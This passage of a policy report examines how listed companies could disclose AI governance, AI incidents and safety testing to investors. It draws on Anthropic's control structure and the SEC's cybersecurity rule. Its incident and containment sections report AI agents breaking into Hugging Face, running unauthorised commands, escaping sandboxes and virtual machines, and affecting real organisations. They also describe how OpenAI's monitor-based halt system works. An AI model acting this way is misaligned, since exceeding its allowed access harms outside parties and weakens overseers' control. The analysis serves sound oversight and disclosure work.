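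The best reply is that a published structure creates a record that shareholders and courts can later use to judge directors. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets shareholders sue directors who in bad faith fail to monitor the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no process requiring managers to report on it and no regular schedule for discussing it. A good AI governance disclosure covers the same three points. If the insurer publishes that its committee receives a quarterly report, shareholders know which documents to ask for, and a missing report is evidence against the directors.

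This reply is limited because a court might not consider a chatbot as central to a retailer as food safety was to a company that made only ice cream. Bad faith is also hard to prove, so directors who set up a committee and attended its meetings will usually win even if they oversaw AI poorly. A published structure can therefore protect directors as well as expose them. The threshold makes the record more useful, because a chair who received a 48-hour warning and did nothing has much less of an excuse.

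In Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, lawyers at Alston & Bird link the need for board supervision of AI to growing litigation risk. Shareholder votes put much less pressure on directors. Henderson and Smith report that S&P 500 directors won 96 per cent support on average in 2026, and that the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees won 97 per cent.

### Anthropic's voting and trust structure

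Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no chance of voting out directors they think are handling AI badly, whereas shareholders at most listed companies can at least try. Any account of how Anthropic makes safety decisions therefore has to cover who controls the company. This control structure was still a plan when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. The share sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the structure is now in force.

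Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describe five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, for all the shares together | Yes |
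| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees | Only on specified protections | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single share carries a majority of the general vote, so the prospectus warns that Class A votes will usually make no difference to the result, Lichtenberg reports. The only exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Directors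 would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors would still find it hard to change the board quickly.

This arrangement could help or harm safety. The directors can delay a profitable model without fearing that investors will remove them, but investors who think Anthropic is taking too much risk can't remove them either. The effect depends largely on the trustees, who hold no shares in the company and whom Anthropic (2026) describes as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. One of the five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Sitting trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before choosing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei.

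Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees Lichtenberg names fit that description, since they come from global health, national security, economics and physics. The trust's defenders could answer that its job is to choose directors, not to evaluate models. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the trust agreement was not public. Without it, outsiders cannot fully check how someone might dissolve the trust.

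Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock, respectively, but have no general vote. Anthropic's suppliers also have influence through contracts that set the conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that its own testers considered dangerous, the trustees could not stop them directly, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to advise against the release or replace directors, which might take longer than the release. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the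 final say over releasing such a model. The trust's original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), gives trustees advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, but a release that never reaches the board might not trigger that notice.

OpenAI has disclosed more directly who can halt a release. Its agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes its Safety and Security Committee to do so, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee may never use that power, and many directors of the non-profit it belongs to also sit on the commercial company's board. But outsiders at least know which body to question after a bad release.

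Anthropic could close much of this gap in a few sentences by stating who can block a release, which test results they must see first and when the trustees hear about a disagreement. Its annual self-assessment, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), already ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use it to show how the arrangement works in practice, by recording whether they had objected to a release and what happened next.

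## AI incidents and the cybersecurity model

In July 2023, the SEC (2023) adopted a rule that requires listed companies to report serious cybersecurity failures. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers individual incidents, and Item 106 of Regulation S-K covers the yearly description of how a company manages the risk. US law does not specifically require a listed company to tell investors when one of its AI systems fails. The AI Disclosures Project used the cybersecurity rule as the model for its own proposal.

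The SEC had tried guidance first. In 2011 its staff explained how existing disclosure items applied to cyberattacks, and in 2018 the Commission added its own guidance. The Commission thought that companies still disclosed too little and that investors had trouble finding and comparing the disclosures. If the SEC issued the AI guidance its Investor Advisory Committee requested, AI disclosure would be roughly where cybersecurity disclosure was in 2011.

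### From discovery to filing

A company first has to decide whether it has had a cybersecurity incident. The rule defines one as an "unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", on or through the company's information systems, that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. Confidentiality fails when outsiders can read private data, integrity when someone alters data or programs, and availability when a system stops working. The SEC generally treats an accident as unauthorised, so a company that exposes customer records by mistake has had an incident. The definition also covers systems that the company uses but does not own, so a company cannot escape the rule by outsourcing all its computing.

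The company then decides whether the incident is material, using the same test as for any other information. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because reputational harm or the theft of information may matter to investors before anyone can estimate the loss in dollars. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It can take time to investigate, but if it already knows that intruders took its most important data, it cannot delay the decision until it learns the full extent of the incident. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time and extending the internal deadlines for rating an incident's severity.

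The deadline of four business days runs from when the company decides the incident is material, rather than when it discovers it. If a retailer discovers an intrusion on Monday 6 July 2026 and concludes on Friday 17 July that it is material, the 8-K is due on Thursday 23 July, 17 days after the discovery.

In the filing, the company describes the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact. The SEC had also proposed that companies state whether the incident was continuing, whether they had fixed it and whether intruders had taken or altered data. It dropped all three after companies complained that the details would help attackers. Companies can leave out technical information if disclosing it would hamper their response. If they don't have some of the required information when they file, they must add it later in an amended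 8-K.

A company can delay disclosure for security reasons only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days, and can then be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, it can be extended by a final 60 days, but only for national security. The retailer could therefore delay disclosure until 20 November at the latest, unless the SEC itself granted more time.

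### The annual description

Item 106 sets the content of Item 1C, the cybersecurity item in the 10-K. A company should describe its processes, "if any", for managing material cybersecurity risks, including whether these processes are part of its wider risk management, whether it hires outside assessors or auditors, and whether it has a way to oversee risks from its suppliers. It must also name any board committee responsible for these risks and explain how the committee is informed about them.

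The final rule requires much less disclosure than the SEC had proposed. The proposal would also have covered how companies prevent and detect attacks, how they would recover, what they changed after earlier incidents, how often the board discusses cybersecurity and which directors have expertise in it. The SEC dropped these items to avoid helping attackers or dictating how companies run their defences.

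An AI item copied from Item 106 would have the same cuts. It would not require companies to disclose how often the board receives reports or how many alarms there were in the past year, the details that largely made the insurer's disclosure in the previous section useful. Item 106 also does not apply to registration statements, although the Investor Advisory Committee had asked for that, arguing that companies about to list may face higher cybersecurity risks. A frontier developer going public would therefore not have to give the annual description until its first 10-K.

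### Attempts to repeal the rule

The rule's text appears not to have changed since 2023, but financial companies are trying to get rid of it. A petition to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies has drawn public responses, which the SEC has collected in *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 five banking and securities associations urged the SEC to rescind Item 106 as well, or else to narrow both items and add a safe harbour for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. In the letter itself, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the associations extend the request to foreign companies listed in the US.

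The associations wrote in response to the SEC chair's review of Regulation S-K, so they had a receptive audience. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in June, but anyone who proposes an AI item modelled on the cybersecurity rule has to consider that the SEC may cut that rule back.

### What companies have filed

By March 2024, 11 companies had reported under Item 1.05, and their filings contained little about financial impact. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found that the companies were disclosing incidents before they had analysed that impact. The SEC had expected most companies to work out the financial effects while deciding whether an incident was material, so it thought four business days would be enough time to file.

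Some early filers also used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division discouraged this in a statement quoted in Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Companies then began to report such incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary item for other events. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 of them under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. It found that recent filings, especially those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about the affected systems and data.

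Later counts differ. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), reporting Debevoise's figures for May 2026, gives 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups. By mid-June, the commercial dataset *Cybersecurity Disclosures* from edgar.tools listed 71 incidents at 48 companies under Item 1.05. The gap is too large to be explained by a few extra weeks, so the two sources probably count different things.

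Even the higher number, 71 incidents, is only about 15 per cent of what the SEC expected. For its estimate of paperwork costs, the agency assumed 200 such filings a year, or about 480 by the time of the Debevoise count. Perhaps few incidents were material, or perhaps companies set a high threshold for materiality. It is unclear from the counts which. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the SEC had not yet penalised anyone specifically for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, so companies had little reason to fear setting the threshold too high.

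### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Some definitions exclude near misses. The OECD runs a monitor of AI-related news that puts plausible future harm in a separate category, "AI hazard". The monitor's automated classifier labelled an article warning of AI-assisted attacks on the financial sector a hazard because it described no attack that had already caused harm. The classifier labelled a large service outage an "AI incident" because an AI system was among the services affected, even though the company denied that AI was the cause.

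For securities purposes, it seems better to count near misses as incidents and require companies to report only the material ones. The SEC made the same choice about cyberattacks. Many companies wanted the definition limited to actual harm, but the agency kept the word "jeopardizes" because companies have to report an incident only if it is material. A near miss in an AI test can be material if it makes a large later loss more likely.

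### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents also ran unauthorised commands on OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI is private and files no 8-Ks, but treating it as a listed company makes these events a good test of the rule.

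The commands on OpenAI's own computers easily fit the definition, because they were unauthorised, ran on the company's systems and put the integrity of those systems at risk. The definition does not require an outside attacker, so it also covers an intrusion by the company's own software.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition badly, though many people would consider it the more serious event. The agents acted through OpenAI's systems without authorisation, but the definition covers only danger to the reporting company's own systems and information, and the systems in danger were Hugging Face's. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the break-in was not a reportable cybersecurity incident. One could argue that Hugging Face's platform is a system OpenAI "uses", because OpenAI distributes some of its models through it. That argument might succeed, but it would be odd for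 a company's duty to report its software's attack on someone else to depend on whether the company was the victim's customer.

Hugging Face clearly had a cybersecurity incident, but it is also private, so it would not have had to file. A listed company that kept its models or data on the platform would have had to consider whether the break-in was material to its business. The SEC accepts that one incident may be reportable for some affected companies and not for others.

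OpenAI would have had to file a report about the incident on its own computers only if it was material. Repairs might cost almost nothing compared with the company's value, but the SEC says that harm to reputation and customer relationships, and possible lawsuits or regulatory action, can also be material. All of these are foreseeable when a company's product has attacked another business. There is a good case that a reasonable investor would want to know, although the company's lawyers could argue that the commands alone, without the break-in, were minor.

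An AI item could close the gap by covering harm that a company's AI system does to other people's systems. It would need to apply during testing and before release, since these agents were under evaluation and not serving customers.

### A wrong answer and a lost supplier

Suppose a bank makes a profit of $1 billion a year, and its AI assistant wrongly tells 80,000 customers that they can close a savings account early without a fee. The bank honours the promise at a cost of $75 each, or $6 million. This is an AI incident but not a cybersecurity incident, because nobody broke in, no system stopped working and no private data leaked. It would also be a cybersecurity incident if the assistant revealed other customers' balances. At 0.6 per cent of annual profit, the loss is probably immaterial by size. If the assistant had misled 1.2 million customers, the cost would be $90 million, or 9 per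 cent of profit, and an AI item would very likely apply.

The cybersecurity rule's definition of an incident includes a series of related occurrences, so a company has to consider their combined effect. An AI disclosure item needs the same wording, because a model can repeat a small mistake many times before anyone notices, and the errors could be material together even if no single one is.

An insurer might process claims with a model that runs on a supplier's computers. If an attack or a technical fault takes the supplier offline, the insurer has probably had a cybersecurity incident, because a system it uses has become unavailable and accidents count. If the supplier withdraws the model, the insurer may suffer the same stoppage, but nothing unauthorised has happened because the supplier was entitled to withdraw it. The insurer might still have to file an 8-K under another item if a material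 contract ended early. A supplier's update that makes the model reject more valid claims would fall outside both items.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident under the SEC's rule? | AI incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run commands on their developer's own computers | Yes | Yes, at least as a near miss |
| Agents break into another company | Doubtful for the developer, yes for the victim | Yes |
| Assistant gives many customers a wrong answer | No, unless it exposes private data | Yes |
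| Attack or fault takes a supplier's model offline | Probably | Depends on whether the definition includes failures that AI did not cause |
| Supplier withdraws its model | No | Doubtful, since the model did not malfunction |
| Supplier's update makes a model reject valid claims | No | Yes |

The AI Disclosures Project's proposed 8-K item could apply to the withdrawn model, because it covers changes as well as failures. But a customer may know very little about what went wrong at its supplier. Under the cybersecurity rule, companies generally do not have to seek information outside their normal channels of communication with a supplier, so an insurer with a weak contract could lawfully file a very short report.

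### Tracing 307 incidents into filings

Strauss and colleagues' collection of AI-related 8-Ks includes only what companies filed, so it can't show which failures they left out. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, instead began with incidents and looked for them in filings.

The researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from media reports. It held 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, unnamed actors or organisations they could not identify with confidence. For each of the 307, they searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

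| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the incident's technology and its type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194, it matched just one. For example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned about chatbots or about misinformation without connecting the two.

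Most of the disclosed incidents had a financial or legal effect. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring item linked to Cruise, its self-driving car unit. No company specifically disclosed any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

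Chincholikar and Chawla had a second person code 68 of the incidents. The second coder agreed with the original classification 85 per cent of the time but disagreed on all three "legal consequence" cases, so the figure of four is more reliable than the combined figure of seven. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing that their search had missed. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. At that rate, the search would have missed about 21 disclosures across all 300 such incidents, three times the number it found. Even then, more than 90 per cent of the incidents would have no specific disclosure.

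Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents. Excluding the five companies with the most incidents raises the share of incidents with specific or legal disclosure from 2.3 to 7.5 per cent, but leaves only 53 incidents. If materiality drives disclosure, we would expect some difference of this kind, because the same failure matters less to a company as large as Alphabet than to a smaller one.

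None of this shows that the companies broke the law. No rule required them to report AI incidents, and Chincholikar and Chawla did not assess whether the incidents were material. Many probably weren't, since a news story about a chatbot's silly answer can enter the database without the company being harmed. In 22 cases, the listed company had only hosted someone else's content or use of AI, or was merely mentioned. The search excluded earnings calls, press releases and company websites, so investors may have heard about some incidents elsewhere.

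Some of the 278 general warnings might be misleading in the way investors alleged Alphabet's filings were over Google+, but the study did not check this, or whether companies added the wording after the incident. It does show that investors can't reconstruct even the publicly known record of AI failures from filings. An AI disclosure item limited to material events would add the larger failures but leave out most of the 307.

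### Reporting to governments

Governments want incident reports for other reasons, such as warning possible victims and spotting patterns across companies. Their reporting thresholds therefore differ from the SEC's, and they usually keep the reports confidential. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) proposes tying cyber reporting duties to the policy purposes they serve. The same approach would help with AI, where the purposes are at least as varied.

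| Duty | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | The public |
| Federal critical-infrastructure law (pending rule) | Companies in critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA |
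| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet applicable) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days | National market-surveillance authorities |

Congress passed the critical-infrastructure law in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA finishes its rule. SC Media expected the final rule in the autumn (*CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). In the meantime, CISA has expanded its incident form to collect details of attackers' methods. These details would help other companies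 defend themselves, but most investors would have no use for them.

California's threshold is much higher than the words "safety incident" suggest. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers must report four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if death or injury results;
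- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July events apparently injured no one, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the remaining possible ground for reporting them to California is deception. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer might not apply, because the agents were being evaluated on their hacking ability. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A developer could therefore have a strong case for disclosing such an event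 to investors even when it is doubtful that California law requires a report to the state.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering it. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the European Commission's AI Office within five days.

The US has no central register of AI failures comparable to those for aviation or medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for a national database where companies could report such failures. Most of the 307 incidents would be better reported there than in an 8-K, because a failure that is trivial for one company may be part of a pattern across many. Investors would benefit only if the government published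 at least summaries of the reports.

### Early notice and incomplete facts

Investors benefit from prompt disclosure because, while an incident remains secret, the shares trade at the wrong price and employees or the attackers can profit from knowing about it. The SEC also cites research finding that state data-breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent, apparently because people who knew about a breach could protect themselves. Customers could likewise protect themselves if they learned that an AI assistant had given them wrong financial advice, although an 8-K is a poor way to reach them.

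Critics worry most about incidents that a company has not yet stopped. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* argues that announcing these on a short deadline creates security risks. The intruder may learn that the company has noticed, and other attackers may try to exploit the same weakness there or at other companies that use the same software. The SEC accepted that some risk remained but thought that investors' need for timely information justified it. It cited a study that found no evidence that cybersecurity risk disclosures helped hackers plan attacks. That study predates the rule and examined risk factors written under the 2011 guidance, so it is weak evidence about the effects of announcing an ongoing incident.

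The risk that disclosing an AI incident will help attackers depends on the type of failure. When a company's own agents misbehave, it can shut them down before it files, and there may be no outside attacker to alert. Publicising a method of getting past a model's safeguards is more dangerous. Software makers can often patch a flaw, but AI developers may need to retrain the model or add new filters, and small variations on the method may still work. An AI item should therefore let companies leave out the method, as Item 1.05 does. The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure would also be worth copying, for example when a model has given someone usable help with a biological weapon.

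Incomplete facts are a bigger problem for AI incidents than for ordinary cyberattacks. Investigators can often establish fairly soon which commands an agent ran, but they may need months to work out why it ran them and whether other copies of the model would do the same. The answers to those two questions matter most for estimating future losses. A hurried filing could cause needless alarm or, worse, include a reassuring explanation that later turns out to be false.

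This is a reason to limit the first report more than to delay it. A company can state what happened, which systems and customers were affected and what the company does not yet know, then amend the filing later. It can give technical details to a government agency immediately and in confidence. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields indicating that people's willingness to report depends partly on confidential or non-punitive channels. The SEC has removed one obstacle to using both routes, at least for cyberattacks, by confirming that telling the government about an incident is not in itself an admission that it is material.

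## Safety testing, deployment controls and containment

Incident reports reach investors after something has gone wrong, but developers also do a great deal of work to find and prevent failures beforehand. Companies tend to describe all of this work as "safety", though it includes practices that differ in important ways. A safety test is a structured trial of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that could cause harm. A deployment control limits who can use a system and for what purposes, and sets how that use is monitored. Containment keeps a system under development or test from accessing systems that are off limits to it.

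### How the three differ

Safety tests can provide evidence that a model is dangerous, such as by showing that it can write working attack software, but the danger stays the same until someone acts on the results. Deployment controls reduce the danger once customers have access. Containment matters mostly before then, when the model may not have finished its safety training.

Investors need to know whether a company is describing tests of a model or tests of the safeguards added to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that want it must apply through a verification programme. A test of the underlying model therefore applies to both products, but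 a test of Fable's safeguards reveals little about Mythos.

To find out the worst a model can do, testers usually switch off its controls. Containment is then the main protection for everyone else, and in 2026 it failed several times under these conditions. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The four incidents in Anthropic's prospectus all happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

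The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

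### What to disclose and what to keep back

The same few questions work for all three subjects, though the answers differ.

| | Safety test | Deployment control | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model version, type of harm, whether safeguards were on | Products, customers and uses it covers | Training runs, tests and outside partners it covers |
| Who did it | Staff or outsiders, and on what terms | Who grants access and who can override the control | Who runs the environment and who tries to break out of it |
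| Threshold | Result that would delay or restrict release | Behaviour that leads to a block or suspension | Event that counts as an escape or triggers a halt |
| Result | Failures out of attempts, with earlier models' results | Share of attacks stopped and of legitimate users blocked | Number and severity of escapes, time taken to stop them |
| Exceptions | Tests skipped or cut short | Customers with looser limits | Environments with live internet access |
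| Decision | Release, restrict, delay or retrain | Tighten, relax or withdraw | Pause, resume or rebuild |
| Keep confidential | Dangerous prompts and answers | Exact filter rules and warning signals | Network layout and unrepaired flaws |

Few disclosures cover all of this, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, connects three of the main elements: a threshold, a result and a decision. The threshold is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI believes its Astra model meets that level and has therefore decided to require stronger safeguards. An investor who knows nothing about hacking can still follow that sequence and ask what the safeguards will cost.

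Developers leave the threshold vague more often than any other element. Anthropic had experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks and asked graders how long it would have taken to reproduce the work without the model. The graders estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher estimate would have changed it. Without that number, an investor can't tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold or well below it.

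OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out the possibility, even though it had no direct evidence. A filing that reports a crossed threshold should state whether the model demonstrated the ability or the company was taking a precaution, because the two have different implications for future restrictions.

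The terms of outside testing matter as much as the tester's name. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. These details do not make the work unreliable, but "independently tested" would be a poor summary of it.

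Disclosing control failures takes little effort and is useful to readers. Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity as low and said it was reporting the incident for transparency.

#### How much evidence to publish

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, with some redactions. Rival developers could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

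Most investors couldn't assess that evidence, so it belongs in a technical report. But Cotra's complaint applies to filings too. A company's claims to investors should be precise enough that the technical evidence could contradict them. "We test our models extensively" is too vague to meet this standard. A company could instead write, "We tested whether every model we released this year could help with biological weapons, and delayed one."

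OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes attacks that OpenAI asked its own models to make on its containment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. An investor needs to know that such weaknesses existed and whether OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training, but does not need to know exactly how the models exploited them.

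### OpenAI's halt system and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's precautions from training to release. OpenAI says it trains its most capable models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

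*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how the system works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it either raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

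The 35 seconds sound reassuring, but they start from the decision to intervene, as OpenAI's *Control Room* makes clear. The time that matters is

time to notice + time to decide + up to 35 seconds

Suppose a monitor takes ten minutes to detect that an agent is misbehaving and an engineer takes five more to decide what to do. The agent then has up to 15 minutes and 35 seconds to do damage, and halving the final 35 seconds would shorten this by only 2 per cent. An automatic pause would remove the engineer's five minutes but not the monitor's ten. Investors would learn more from the longest detection time in the past year and the number of problems that people found after the monitor missed them.

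Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Customer services have separate arrangements, so the 35-second figure does not apply to a faulty chatbot. Control Room also rejects requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is the safer choice, but a fault in the system could halt frontier research.

Containment also has direct financial effects. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If OpenAI were listed, two interruptions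 to its main research within two months would be hard to leave out of its MD&A, regardless of the danger to the public.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power operators already prepare them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new abilities emerge in complex ways at each level of capability.

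A listed developer should keep that qualification in its filings. The statement "We prepare a safety case for every frontier model" would suggest a document that meets the standard used for a nuclear reactor, and investors could reasonably feel misled if it turned out to be a set of early guidelines.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates such an argument. It breaks the conclusion on misalignment into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In an annual report, a company could use one paragraph to tell investors which claims had become weaker since the previous year. This would be much more useful than the overall rating alone.

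### The sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten days before its shares began trading. It had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also presented the result as an improvement.

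If Anthropic's first 10-K said "Our newest model is twelve times less likely to escape containment," the arithmetic would be right, since 39 divided by 3.1 is about 12.6. Investors could safely conclude that Mythos 5.2 left this sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did, because the gap is too large to be chance unless the number of scenarios was tiny.

They could not conclude that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5. Percentages without counts hide how uncertain they are. If Anthropic ran 64 scenarios, two escapes would give 3.1 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.8 per cent. With 1,000 scenarios the range narrows to between 2.1 and 4.4 per cent, which still includes Opus 5.5's 3.3. (Both ranges assume that the scenarios are independent. Many variations on one design would carry less information.)

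The comparison also depends on which older model is used. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The new model therefore looks like a breakthrough when compared with Mythos 5, but like a return to normal when compared with Opus 5.5. A fair disclosure would give both comparisons, and the figure for Mythos 5.1, which came in between.

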